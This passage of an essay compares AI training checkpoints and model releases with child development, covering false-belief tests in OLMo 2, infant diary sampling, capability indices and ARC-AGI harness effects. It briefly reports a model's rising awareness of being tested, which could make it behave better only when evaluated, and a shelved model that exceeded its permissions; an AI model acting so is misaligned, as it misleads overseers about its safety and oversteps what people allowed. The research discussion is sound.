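Rivière and colleagues also tested whether the 13-billion-weight model could follow the events of each story, which is probably necessary for tracking beliefs about those events. They had it complete sentences about where the object was at the start and at the end, who had moved it, and who had put it in its first location.

As one would expect, the model's answers about the object's two locations and about who moved it generally improved earlier than its false-belief answers. They also reached higher accuracy. But the model never learned to say who had first put the object away. When asked who put the wine in the garage, it tended to choose Marta, who took it out, instead of David, who had put it there. This bias persisted throughout pretraining, and rewording the questions at the last checkpoint did not remove it.

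The failure is strange because the task seems to depend on knowing who put the wine in the garage. David expects to find it there because that's where he left it. A model that can predict where David will look but can't identify who put the wine there probably isn't reasoning from one coherent account of the story.

The model also made mistakes about Marta's beliefs. She moved the wine herself, so she always knows that it is in the fridge. Yet when the last sentence was about what Marta "thinks", the model tended to choose the garage, and it did so more often in stories where David had a false belief. The stories about Marta are a useful control because the right answer is always the fridge, so any effect of David's absence is an error.

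### Shortcut, partial ability or ordinary pragmatics

These results may mean that the models rely on a shortcut. The story of an object that is moved while somebody is away is very common in psychology, so OLMo 2's training data probably included versions of it, though not these 192. A model could learn that such stories usually end with the character looking in the wrong place, especially after the word "thinks". The errors about Marta are strong evidence for something like this.

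That kind of shortcut doesn't explain everything, however. With "goes to get", the model with 13 billion weights chose "garage" 54% of the time when David was out and 10% when he watched. The largest model chose it 83% and 25% of the time, respectively. Both models' answers therefore depended on whether David saw the move. Rivière and colleagues suggest that the models may have several overlapping sensitivities instead of a single ability to understand minds.

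The bias from "thinks" may also be a normal part of understanding language. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) compared 41 open models with 613 people, who each read one of the stories, in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. People were also more likely to choose the first location after "thinks", and the size of this effect was close to the middle of the models' range. Learning from text alone could in principle produce this bias.

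Only 14 of the 41 models were reliably sensitive to what the character had seen, and in every one of them the effect was smaller than in people. The best models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion weights, got 74.5% of the answers right, compared with 82.7% for people and 56.4% for the average model. The 74.5% is higher than the 64% average for the last pretraining checkpoint, perhaps because the released models had further training or because the scoring differed. None of the models was a current frontier model, so the comparison doesn't show what the strongest systems can do.

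Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that disputes like this persist because some researchers ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, while others ask whether it arrives at them by the same kind of computation. They draw an analogy to a program that looks up products in a table, which can match a person's answers without doing any multiplication. Adding entries to the table would improve the program's score without changing its method.

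Hu and colleagues also describe how a story's wording can lead a learner to answer a question about beliefs incorrectly. Psychologists often act out false-belief stories with dolls while the child watches. In a written story, somebody has chosen every word, and readers reasonably look for a reason for each choice. A reader who has just learned that David watched Marta move the wine may wonder why the writer says that he "thinks" it is somewhere. A wrong answer could then reflect attention to the wording more than a failure to understand what David believes.

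This explanation probably accounts for some of the errors on true beliefs, since people show the bias too. It doesn't account for a model that gets 19% of those questions right, or for one that misjudges Marta because David was out. Partial ability together with an exaggerated response to "thinks" seems to fit the results best. That response also resembles the child's "goed", since in both cases the learner applies an often useful pattern where it doesn't belong.

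Children's errors fade, making their development U-shaped, but the model's pretraining ended soon after its accuracy dropped, so nobody knows whether it would have recovered. The largest model scored 35% on the same questions, compared with 19% for the 13-billion-weight model, but this is a difference between two models, not a recovery in either. A second important difference is that Marcus could link children's errors to a measured rise in their use of "-ed". A comparable test for OLMo 2 would measure, at each checkpoint, how much the word "thinks" raises the probability the model assigns to a false belief in ordinary text, and check whether this effect grows just before accuracy falls.

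### Two other reversals

A model can also lose a skill while its training loss keeps improving. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on a task they could solve either by reading the right label from examples in the input (in-context learning) or by memorizing the labels in their weights. In-context learning appeared first, then faded as memorization took over, even though the loss kept falling. Both methods worked on the training data, so the network could keep reducing its loss without in-context learning. Someone who stopped testing when the skill appeared would have wrongly assumed that the finished network had it.

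Longer pretraining can also make a model harder to improve afterwards. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer and colleagues (2025) compared checkpoints of an earlier OLMo model with 1 billion weights. After the same post-training, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% lower on several standard tests than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to weights becoming more sensitive as pretraining continues, so that the same later changes do more damage. The harm, which appeared only after post-training, comes from experience rather than maturation. It is closer to a critical period than anything Constantinescu and colleagues found when they introduced a second language late.

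### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

A developer who dislikes what late training did to a model can load an earlier checkpoint, with exactly the weights it had then, and use that instead. A child who has started to say "goed" can't go back to how they were a month before, so a researcher can't see what would have happened from that point with different input.

Developers can also *branch* from a checkpoint by training several copies of it in different ways. This would be a good way to investigate the reversal in OLMo 2. Two copies would start from a checkpoint just before the drop. One would continue with the original data, and the other would get extra text in which characters "think" things that are true. If accuracy on true beliefs fell only in the first copy, the way people use "think" would be a likely cause. Kouwenhoven and colleagues propose pretraining on data without standard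 false-belief stories. Branching would allow researchers to remove those stories only late in training, which would take much less compute. If the drop came after 4 trillion of 5 trillion tokens, each copy would need only a fifth of the full run. The nearest human equivalent is a study of identical twins such as Gesell and Thompson's, but twins have already had different experiences by the time a study begins.

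Copies can even be *merged*, usually by averaging their weights. With three copies, each weight in the merged model is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\tfrac13(\theta_1+\theta_2+\theta_3)$$

Merging models tends to work when the copies branched from the same checkpoint and have not moved far apart. OLMo 2's developers merge models in mid-training, a phase between pretraining and post-training. A merged model has several training histories, so a single curve over training steps can't fully describe how it developed. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found no clear difference between scores at the start and end of mid-training when they counted a story as correct only if the model got both endings right.

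Going back to an earlier checkpoint of the 13-billion-weight model would probably improve its results on "thinks" stories about true beliefs but worsen them on "goes to get" stories about false ones. Choosing the checkpoint with the best test score can also mislead developers, because some checkpoints score well by luck. If 50 models each guessed independently on 48 questions, the best of them would typically get about 66% right. Checkpoints from one run are not independent, so the effect would usually be smaller, but a developer should still test the chosen checkpoint on new questions.

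## Infant skills recorded daily and AI models seen only at release

Researchers could see OLMo 2's accuracy fall late in training because its developers publish their checkpoints. The developers of most leading models don't, so outsiders see only releases, which can be months apart. Psychologists who visit a child once a month have a similar problem. One group measured how much they miss by starting with daily records of infants and discarding most of the days.

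### Thirty-two motor skills, day by day

Adolph, Robinson and colleagues (2008), in *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?*, asked the parents of 11 infants to fill in a daily checklist over the first 18 months of life. It covered 32 skills, including sitting, crawling, standing and walking, each with a strict definition. An infant counted as standing, for example, after balancing for at least three seconds without holding on to anything. Parents ticked a skill if they saw it at any time that day. (A twelfth family gave up after three months because the work was too grueling.)

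The researchers left out records with too many missing days, which gave them 261 series, each for one infant and one skill. Only 41 series (15.7%) had a clean start, with the skill absent up to some day and present afterwards. (A few of these also had a clean end, because infants stop doing some things, such as crawling.) In the other 220, the skill switched between present and absent between 3 and 72 times, with an average of 13. One infant stood for the first time and then stood every day. Another switched between standing and not standing 21 times over several weeks.

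To imitate less frequent visits, the researchers kept every second day's entry, then every third, and so on up to every 31st. They filled each gap by assuming the infant still did whatever the last entry recorded. They repeated this for every possible starting day so that the result wouldn't depend on which one they chose.

| Gap between observations | Average number of switches | Series that look like one clean step |
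|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 11.74 | 15.7% |
| 7 days | 2.51 | About 59% |
| 1 month | 1.20 | 92.7% |

Most of the loss in sensitivity occurs as the gap between observations grows from one day to a few. *Sampling Development* (Adolph and Robinson, 2011) reports that observing every two days instead of daily cut sensitivity to the switches to 57%. When the gap approached two weeks, the infant with 21 switches looked the same as the one with a single step.

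A simple model explains why the loss is so fast. Suppose an infant stands on any given day with probability $p$, regardless of the day before. Two successive days then differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. If $p$ is 0.5, six weeks contain about 21 switches, and an observer who comes every second day counts about half of them. The real figure of 57% is only slightly higher, so the infants' skills came and went almost at random from one day to the next.

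Some of the switches could be parents' mistakes, but Adolph and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that most were. Eight of the infants had parents who were professors or doctoral students in psychology or anthropology. In an earlier study of 95 less specialized parents, similar diaries matched home visitors' observations on 11 of 12 measures. A parent who has just seen a new skill is also more likely to tick it again by mistake than to miss it, which would reduce the number of recorded switches. The sample is still small and unusual, and it covers only movement, so we can't conclude from it whether a child's understanding of false beliefs comes and goes in the same way.

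The researchers attribute this day-to-day variation to infants practising close to the limit of their ability. An infant's balance may improve gradually, but for some weeks the best attempt of the day lasts just over three seconds on some days and just under on others. Because the pass mark is three seconds, daily records show the skill as present on some days and absent on others. Monthly visits miss this variation, so the skill seems to appear all at once.

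### Errors in the age at which a skill begins

Infrequent visits also put milestones at the wrong age. A skill that comes and goes has no obvious first day, so Adolph and colleagues used a running total that fades over time:

$$A_t=E_t+0.8\,A_{t-1}$$

Here $E_t$ is 1 on a day with the skill and 0 on a day without it. If the infant shows the skill every day, the total $A$ approaches 5. The researchers treated the skill as stable once $A$ passed 75% of that level, and dated its onset to the day $A$ began that rise. Starting from zero, $A$ takes seven consecutive days with the skill to pass the threshold.

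With observations a week apart, the estimated onset of a skill was wrong by an average of 6.3 days. With observations 30 days apart, the average error was 15.1 days, more than a third of the estimates were off by over two weeks, and 59% were too late. The largest error in the study was 109 days. Part of the error comes from the method. The researchers shuffled days within two-week blocks to create more test cases, and the shuffling alone produced an average error of 4.3 days. A weekly schedule adds about two days to that, and a 30-day schedule adds nearly 11.

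Mistaking gradual development for an abrupt change can lead researchers to propose theories for a change that didn't happen. Psychologists used to describe a "naming explosion" at about 18 months, when a child knows around 50 words, and some proposed a major change in thinking to explain it. Later work that Adolph and colleagues cite found that for most children, a steadily accelerating curve fits word learning better than a sudden shift between two rates.

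Wide gaps between measurements can also hide a stage. Timmons and Preacher (2015), in *The Importance of Temporal Design*, describe a study of when adolescents first try different drugs. Monthly data showed separate stages for alcohol, tobacco and marijuana. Data from every tenth month showed no separate tobacco stage, and teenagers seemed to start using alcohol and tobacco at about the same time.

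### Growth in bursts

Unlike motor skills on a checklist, which are either present or absent, length is continuous, and wide gaps between measurements have the opposite effect: they hide jumps. Lampl, Veldhuis and Johnson (1992), in *Saltation and stasis*, measured 31 infants during their first 21 months, most once or twice a week and three daily. They concluded that the infants grew in bursts of 0.5 to 2.5 cm, separated by 2 to 63 days of no measurable growth. On this account, an infant spends 90–95% of the time not growing.

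The growth charts in doctors' offices look smooth because they use measurements months apart and combine many children. According to Adolph and colleagues' summary of this research, weekly measurements still show bursts, but fewer and larger ones with longer pauses between them, while quarterly measurements show a continuous curve. Slower changes remain visible on the charts. *A novel approach to the analysis of human growth* notes that they still show the spurt at puberty, at around 12 in girls and 14 in boys.

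Closer measurement can also suggest a cause. Another team from the same line of research implanted a sensor across the growing part of a leg bone in lambs and recorded its length every 167 seconds for three weeks. About 90% of the growth happened while the lambs were lying down, although they lay down for only a little over half the time. Monthly height measurements could not have revealed this link between growth and taking weight off the legs.

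Researchers still dispute whether children grow only in bursts, a claim that the review *Interactions between Growth of Muscle and Stature* calls contentious. Suki and Frey (2017), in *A time-varying biased random walk approach to human growth*, accept that bursts exist but think measurements are too inaccurate to show whether they are clearly distinct from continuous growth. Infants grow about 0.7 mm a day in their first year, so if they were measured only to the nearest 5 mm, steady growth would look like a jump about once a week. Johnson, Veldhuis and Lampl (1996), in *Is growth saltatory?*, questioned a statistical test that other researchers had used to distinguish bursts from continuous growth.

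Suki and Frey also built a model in which children grow only in bursts, about every 10 days for boys and 11 for girls. The model reproduced the average curve on the World Health Organization's growth charts to within about 0.7 cm. Continuous growth could produce the same curve, so a smooth chart can't be used to tell whether children grow continuously or in bursts.

### A steady index of released models

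Sparse observation can therefore make a yes-or-no measure appear to change abruptly when it didn't, and it can hide an abrupt change in a continuous measure. Public records of AI progress include both kinds of measure.

The best-known continuous measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organization Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into one score. The scale is arbitrary, according to Globaia, a site that charts the index. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and earlier scores can shift by a few points as it adds models and tests.

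Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year, which is 70% of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The rise was slower before that. In its newsletter, Epoch AI estimates about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, and notes that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. As with a toddler's vocabulary after the first steps, the rate of growth changed but there was no sudden jump in level.

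The individual releases fit the straight line closely. Epoch lists 13 models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, that each had the highest score when they came out. They were released 53 days apart on average. The transition width over release dates is 0.77, compared with 0.8 for a perfectly steady rise.

This steadiness is like that of the growth chart. It is good evidence that the best available model improves at a fairly even rate, but very little evidence of what happens during training. If a model gained five points in two days of training, the index would include only the released version's score.

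The line also depends on how many developers one follows. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.0 in April 2025. The next Meta model in Epoch's data, Muse Spark, scored 152.6 in April 2026. Someone who used only Meta's models would have seen no change for a year and then a jump of 19.5 points in a day. Over the same year, the highest score among all developers rose by 13.9 points in eight steps, none larger than 2.8.

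A record of the best model so far can't go down, so it also omits reversals. Google released three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro between March and June 2025, which Epoch scored at 144.6, 143.0 and 145.8. The margins of error overlap, so the dip may not be real. But even a large, certain dip would not appear in the line of best scores, just as a baby book that records only first steps would leave out the days when the baby went back to crawling.

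### A single test that rises quickly

Results on single tests can look much more abrupt. In ARC-AGI-2, a model gets a few examples of how one grid of coloured squares turns into another, and must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. When Chollet, Knoop and colleagues described the test in May 2025, the best AI systems scored about 3%. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

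The jump is compatible with the steady index. A test is too hard for every model at first and eventually too easy for the best ones, so it measures progress well only in between. One simple way to describe this is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=k\,(C-D)$$

where $p$ is the share of puzzles a model solves, $C$ is its index score, $D$ is the index score at which a model would solve half of them, and $k$ sets how quickly success rises with $C$. In May 2025 the highest index score was o3's 147.1, and Claude Opus 5 has 161.6. If we match 3% to the first and 90.4% to the second, $k$ is about 0.39 and $D$ about 156.

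The rise from 10% to 90% then takes about 11 index points, or less than ten months at 14 points a year. That is a little over 40% of the time between the releases of o1-mini and Opus 5, whereas a straight-line rise would take 80%. Steady improvement on the index therefore looks about twice as concentrated on this test. This curve rests on two points and assumes a shape, so a real one could be steeper or less regular.

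The rise looks even more sudden if people ask only whether any model can solve most of the puzzles. On this curve, the answer changes from no to yes on the day the first model to solve more than 156 is released. Someone who checks once a year could date the change many months late, just as a psychologist who visits an infant too rarely dates standing too late.

The steady index doesn't show that the rapid rise on ARC-AGI-2 is an illusion, because the index, unlike height, is not a physical quantity. Its straight line depends partly on how Epoch's method converts test results into points. If a particular task matters in practice, scores on that task are more relevant than an average, even when they are less steady.

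### Why a series of releases is not one child growing up

Adolph and Robinson warn against inferring one child's path from children of different ages. Today's 6-month-old may not develop by the same path, or for the same reasons, as the 7-month-olds in the same study. This is a bigger problem for AI releases. Of the 13 record scores, ten belong to OpenAI, two to Google and one to Anthropic. Following them is like recording the height of the tallest child in a school every term, which may produce an accurate line but doesn't show how any one child grew.

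Even two releases from one developer can differ in size, design, data and post-training, and developers rarely say by how much. They may or may not share a pretrained model. When a score jumps from one release to the next, any of these differences could be the cause, or it could be chance variation between training runs.

Developers may also have had more chance to prepare newer models for a test. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3, a newer test in the series, became public. On Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It did very well on a puzzle with common rules but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who made Witness, thinks these results are consistent with training on similar puzzles, although his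 test can't identify what data Anthropic used. If Opus 5 was trained on such puzzles, part of the jump between the two models would come from a change in what developers trained them on, not from a general ability reaching a new level.

### A step for society that training did not contain

A model's release date often matters more to users than how the model improved during training. A model may get better at writing school essays gradually during training, but every student with an account gets the finished version on the same day, so teachers see a sudden change.

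Children's milestones reach society gradually because children are born on different days. In a town with 365 births a year, roughly one more toddler starts to walk each day, so the number of walking toddlers would grow smoothly even if each child learned to walk overnight. Copies of a released AI model all have the same weights and arrive together, so their new skills reach society all at once.

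Such a step is real when capability is plotted by release date, and it can happen quickly. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 30.2% (Opus 5) in July 2026 to 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) in early September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A developer can make the step more gradual by admitting users in groups or by releasing intermediate versions more often. Neither choice would change how the model learned, so how abrupt the change is for society depends partly on release policy.

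### Awareness of being tested

Some evidence comes from inside a single training run. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that during one experimental run, the rate at which a model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. This change happened over one model's training steps, so it can't be a difference between two unrelated models, as a gap between releases could be.

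The two numbers still leave the shape of the change open. A single checkpoint from halfway through would narrow it down considerably:

| How awareness might have grown | Rate halfway through |
|---|---|
| In a straight line | 11.3% |
| With the odds multiplying by a constant factor | 6.8% |
| In one sudden step | About 2% or about 20.6% |

With 1,000 test questions, a rate of 11.3% would have a 95% margin of sampling error of about two percentage points in each direction, so researchers could tell these cases apart. Testing a few more checkpoints would show whether awareness came and went before it became stable, as standing does in infants.

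The classic test of self-awareness in children uses a mirror. In *Mirror self-image reactions before age two* (1972), Beulah Amsterdam put a spot of rouge on infants' noses and watched what they did in front of a mirror. A child who touches their own nose has evidently understood that the reflection is theirs. Among children aged 20 to 24 months, 65% recognized themselves.

Amsterdam's 65% is a share of children, each of whom may have recognized the mirror image reliably or not at all, while the 20.6% is a share of one model's responses. A model with that rate has neither passed nor failed a milestone, and it might notice some kinds of test almost every time and others never. The mirror test also requires a child to connect an image with their own body, while a model can recognize a test from its wording, perhaps because it has read about similar tests.

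Awareness of being tested can also affect other measurements, whereas recognizing themselves in a mirror doesn't make toddlers steadier on their feet. A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better during the test than it would otherwise. If its safety score improves over the same steps in which its awareness grows tenfold, researchers can't tell from the score alone whether the model became safer or only better at recognizing tests. They would need to measure both safety and awareness at the same checkpoints.

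### Trained models that the public never sees

The series of releases also has gaps that outsiders usually can't see. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it had permission to do. A chart of public releases leaves this model out, even though somebody measured its abilities.

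Adolph and colleagues filled in at most two missing days in a row and discarded any series in which 5% or more of the entries were missing. Nobody can apply such a rule to AI releases, because developers don't publish a list of the models they trained but didn't release. GPT-6.1 Astra is a rare case in which the press reported such a gap.

The unreleased models are probably not a random selection either. Suppose a developer trains three models in a row, which stay within their permitted limits in 95%, 80% and 96% of tests, and shelves the second because of its score. The public record then shows only 95% and 96%, so the developer's models seem to get steadily more reliable. The full sequence includes a serious drop and has the same U-shape as a child saying "went", then "goed", then "went" again. As developers hold back unsafe models more carefully, it becomes harder to tell from the public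 record how often training produces them.

Shelving a model can also make later progress look more abrupt. Observers have to compare the next release with a model from two steps back, and those who don't know about the shelved model would see one large improvement instead of two smaller ones.

### What more frequent reports would reveal

Developers could fill many of these gaps without releasing any weights, by publishing test scores for a series of checkpoints from each large run, including runs that do not lead to a release. It is hard to say in advance how many checkpoints would be enough. Sound engineers sample at more than twice the highest frequency they want to record, but Adolph and colleagues explain that development has no such rule, because it isn't a regular wave and nobody knows beforehand how fast the important changes are. They advise looking at wide intervals first to find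 the period of change, and then looking as often as possible during and before it.

Following this advice with children requires planning, because nobody can go back to a missed day, but a developer who saves a network's checkpoints can test them later. If there are 1,000 checkpoints and the score only ever rises, the developer can find where it passes 50% in about ten tests, by testing the middle checkpoint, then the middle of the half that contains the crossing, and so on. If the skill comes and goes, this search will find one crossing and miss the others, so the developer should then test all the neighbouring checkpoints too.

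Timmons and Preacher simulated several kinds of growth curve and varied the timing of the measurements. For most of the more complex curves, the estimates were best when the measurements were concentrated where the curve bends most. An S-shaped curve is almost straight in the middle, where it is steepest, and bends most at the beginning and end of the climb, so extra checkpoints may be best placed there. Those at the beginning would also be the most useful for early warning.

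More checkpoints will not help if each test is too small. With 100 questions and a true success rate of 50%, two successive checkpoints will typically differ by about 7 percentage points even if the model has not changed. The nurse with the 5 mm ruler has the same problem. Evaluators should therefore keep the test set-up the same throughout, report the number of questions, and include a continuous score alongside any pass mark.

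Some evidence from children suggests that following one individual improves forecasts. Suki and Frey predicted the height of 27 children at age 6. Predictions based only on each child's length at 1 month explained 35% of the variation in height, and updating them with measurements up to 12 months raised this to 51%. The sample is small, and height is much simpler than an AI model's behaviour, but a developer with a series of checkpoints could test in the same way whether early scores predict later ones.

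Developers may object that such reports would help competitors by showing which changes in training worked. They could give the scores to a government institute or an outside auditor instead, or publish them after a delay. For a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, the most useful information would be when it began to exceed its permissions. If the behaviour appeared in the last tenth of post-training, the developer could examine what changed during that period and retrain from an earlier checkpoint. If it had been growing slowly since pretraining, testing early checkpoints in the next run might reveal it long before the model is finished.

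## One model, two test set-ups: abilities drawn out after training

Testing checkpoints can show how a model's weights changed during training, but a score can also jump while the weights stay the same. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 test with one harness and 99.9% with another.

### The games and the scoring rule

ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of puzzle games without instructions. Each is played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells that changes only when the player presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Every game has several levels. The first is so easy that random play sometimes completes it, and later levels combine the rules from earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered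 only games that at least two of the ten had finished.

Players score well by using few actions. If people typically need $h$ actions to complete a level and the model takes $a$, the model's score for that level is

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game with five levels, a model that never completes the last one can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that only actions in the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

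Under this rule, losing information can lower a model's score sharply. Suppose that people need 20 actions to complete a level, and so does a model that still has the rules it worked out earlier. If the model has lost those rules and needs another 20 actions to rediscover them, its score for the level falls from 100% to 25%.

### What the two harnesses supply

With the *Standard* harness, the model gets a text record of earlier frames and its own replies, which can include notes for later. The harness discards the model's private reasoning after each move and drops the oldest turns when the record gets too long. The *Provider Adapter* harness uses memory features that developers built for their own models. It keeps Astra's reasoning from one move to the next and replaces old turns with a summary, a process called *compaction*.

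ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses on a private set of games, at six settings for how much the model reasons before it replies:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. The gap between the harnesses is 35.9 points at maximum effort and 45.1 at high effort. Effort hardly changes the score with the Provider Adapter. Oddly, with the Standard harness the model scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning works through more of the problem in its visible reply, which stays in the record.

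ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models from different developers, because every model then gets the same minimal harness. But a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness, against the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had made this mistake. Of the 92.1-point gap, 54.9 points separate the two models on the Standard harness, and the other 37.2 come from changing Astra's harness and effort setting.

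Only the 54.9-point difference can reflect progress from one release to the next. The 37.2-point difference can't be growth over time, because both of Astra's scores come from the same weights. That change is abrupt only across test set-ups, and it has no transition width because harnesses have no natural order. If ARC Prize had published the two scores in the opposite order, the same results would have looked like a sudden drop.

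ARC Prize has also changed its policy. In April it planned to keep harnesses out of its official scores. In July, after OpenAI published its own higher score for GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings open to every customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, each with a label.

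### When lost information looks like a missing ability

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI says it thought GPT-5.6 Sol's score was too low because the model could finish much longer video games yet struggled with the benchmark's puzzles. In the records of its attempts, OpenAI saw the model working out the game afresh at every move. Retaining its reasoning and adding compaction raised its score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth.

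OpenAI has a commercial interest in a high score, but its explanation is plausible. It trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so the Standard harness removes something they learned to rely on.

A controlled experiment supports this explanation. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, gave a small OpenAI model a fact, then some routine steps, and then a choice among ten options that depended on the fact. When the model could see the full history, it chose correctly in all 200 trials. When the harness had dropped the fact from the history, it chose correctly in 15, slightly fewer than expected from guessing. When it could look the fact up again, it did so and chose correctly in all 200. A small Anthropic model chose correctly in 0 trials without the fact and 200 with it.

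Lencevicius also broke down the 63-point gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses for another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on four games. Summarizing old turns instead of dropping them closed 43% of the gap. When the prompt also mentioned that the model could take notes, this rose to 86%, even without the model's earlier reasoning. Retaining that reasoning instead of mentioning notes closed the whole gap. Each result rests on one run per game, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that notes and retained reasoning carry forward some of the same information.

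### How much a better set-up adds

Harness effects are often smaller than this. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three programming harnesses and repeated many runs unchanged to see how much scores vary by chance. On the larger of their two main task sets, eight of twelve differences between harnesses were within 5 points. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses typically changed 13% of outcomes, as did rerunning the same harness.

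There were exceptions. With one model, the OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points below the other two, apparently because it did not continue answers that had hit a length limit. With another model, it scored 14 points above one of them.

Lencevicius' experiment suggests why harnesses may matter less in programming. A model that loses track of a file can reopen it, but it may lose a rule it deduced 20 moves earlier in a game unless something preserved it.

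Several other results from 2026 compare the same weights in different set-ups. *PotARCin* (2026) tested a model on grid puzzles with and without an allowance for reasoning. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) let a harness that already built up a memory build up skills and tools too. The ARC Prize Foundation tested a harness that researchers had designed with a few public games in mind.

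| Change to the set-up | Model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | Claude Opus 4.6, grid puzzles | 21.8% | 37.6% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | GPT-5.6 Sol, public ARC-AGI-3 games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Skills and tools as well as memory | Claude Opus 4.8, public ARC-AGI-3 games | 59.3% | 77.5% |
| Skills and tools as well as memory | GPT-5.6 Terra, public ARC-AGI-3 games | 25.9% | 38.2% |
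| Custom harness | Claude Opus 4.6, a version of one ARC-AGI-3 game | 0.0% | 97.1% |
| Custom harness | Claude Opus 4.6, another ARC-AGI-3 game | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The rise from 0.0% to 97.1% shows that Claude Opus 4.6 could read the grid and operate the controls all along. It does not establish how much of the winning strategy came from the model and how much came from the people who built the harness. To show the extreme case, ARC Prize Foundation published a "harness" that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human players' moves, so a model using it could get a perfect score without any ability at the games.

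A harness therefore draws out a model's ability only to the extent that the solution comes from the model. By this standard, Astra's result with the Provider Adapter is good evidence of ability, because the harness preserves the model's own earlier work.

Developers can also draw out an ability with a little further training. For example, some of Zhao and colleagues' Qwen models learned to answer in the multiple-choice format after training that included a modest share of exam questions. The less training this takes, the more of the ability the model probably had already.

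But there is no clear line between drawing out an ability and teaching it. In ARC Prize's 2024 competition, one approach reached 53.5% on the original ARC test with *test-time training*, which briefly adjusts a model's weights during the test. This training might have taught the model something new about each puzzle. Training can also tie an ability to one set-up. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one harness scored up to 29 points lower in another.

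### Tutors and harnesses

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky used the term *zone of proximal development* for the gap between what a child can do alone and what the child can do with help. On his account, a child who can't finish a jigsaw alone but can finish it with a few hints is closer to mastering it than a child whom the same hints don't help.

Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, studied a tutor who helped 30 children aged 3 to 5 build a pyramid from 21 wooden blocks. The tutor let the children do as much as they could, offered spoken advice first, and intervened further only when necessary. Each child's successes and failures determined what the tutor did next. Wood and his co-authors called this kind of help *scaffolding*. The adult takes care of the parts that are beyond the child, so that the child can concentrate on the rest. (People often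 credit Vygotsky with the term, but he did not use it.)

A good tutor does less and less as the child takes over the skill, whereas a harness can stay in place for as long as people use the model. The harness leaves the model's weights unchanged, and its support can even grow as it builds up skills and tools. Astra does learn within a game, in the sense that it works out the rules and keeps them in its notes or reasoning. But these last only as long as the harness keeps them, and without that record Astra would have to work out the same rules again.

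The 1976 study is weak evidence about how much children keep. In *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, Hendrick points out that it was a descriptive paper based on a single tutor. It can't show how much more the children learned than they would have by playing with the blocks on their own.

External help can later become part of a model, which also qualifies the contrast between tutors and harnesses. In 2022, researchers found that language models solve more problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps before the answer, because each step becomes part of the text that the model uses to produce the next one. This method changed only the test set-up, but developers later trained models to reason step by step without such a prompt. According to ARC Prize Foundation, the idea started in outside software wrapped around GPT-3, then moved to internal projects at OpenAI and then into the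 reasoning model o1. The foundation expects the best general ideas in today's harnesses to follow the same path.

This resembles a child taking over the tutor's role, except that a different learner benefits. A child who gets help with the pyramid may build it alone next week. GPT-3's weights stayed the same no matter how often people prompted it to reason in steps, and later models learned the method because developers chose to train them on it.

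### Infants' looking and the false-belief task

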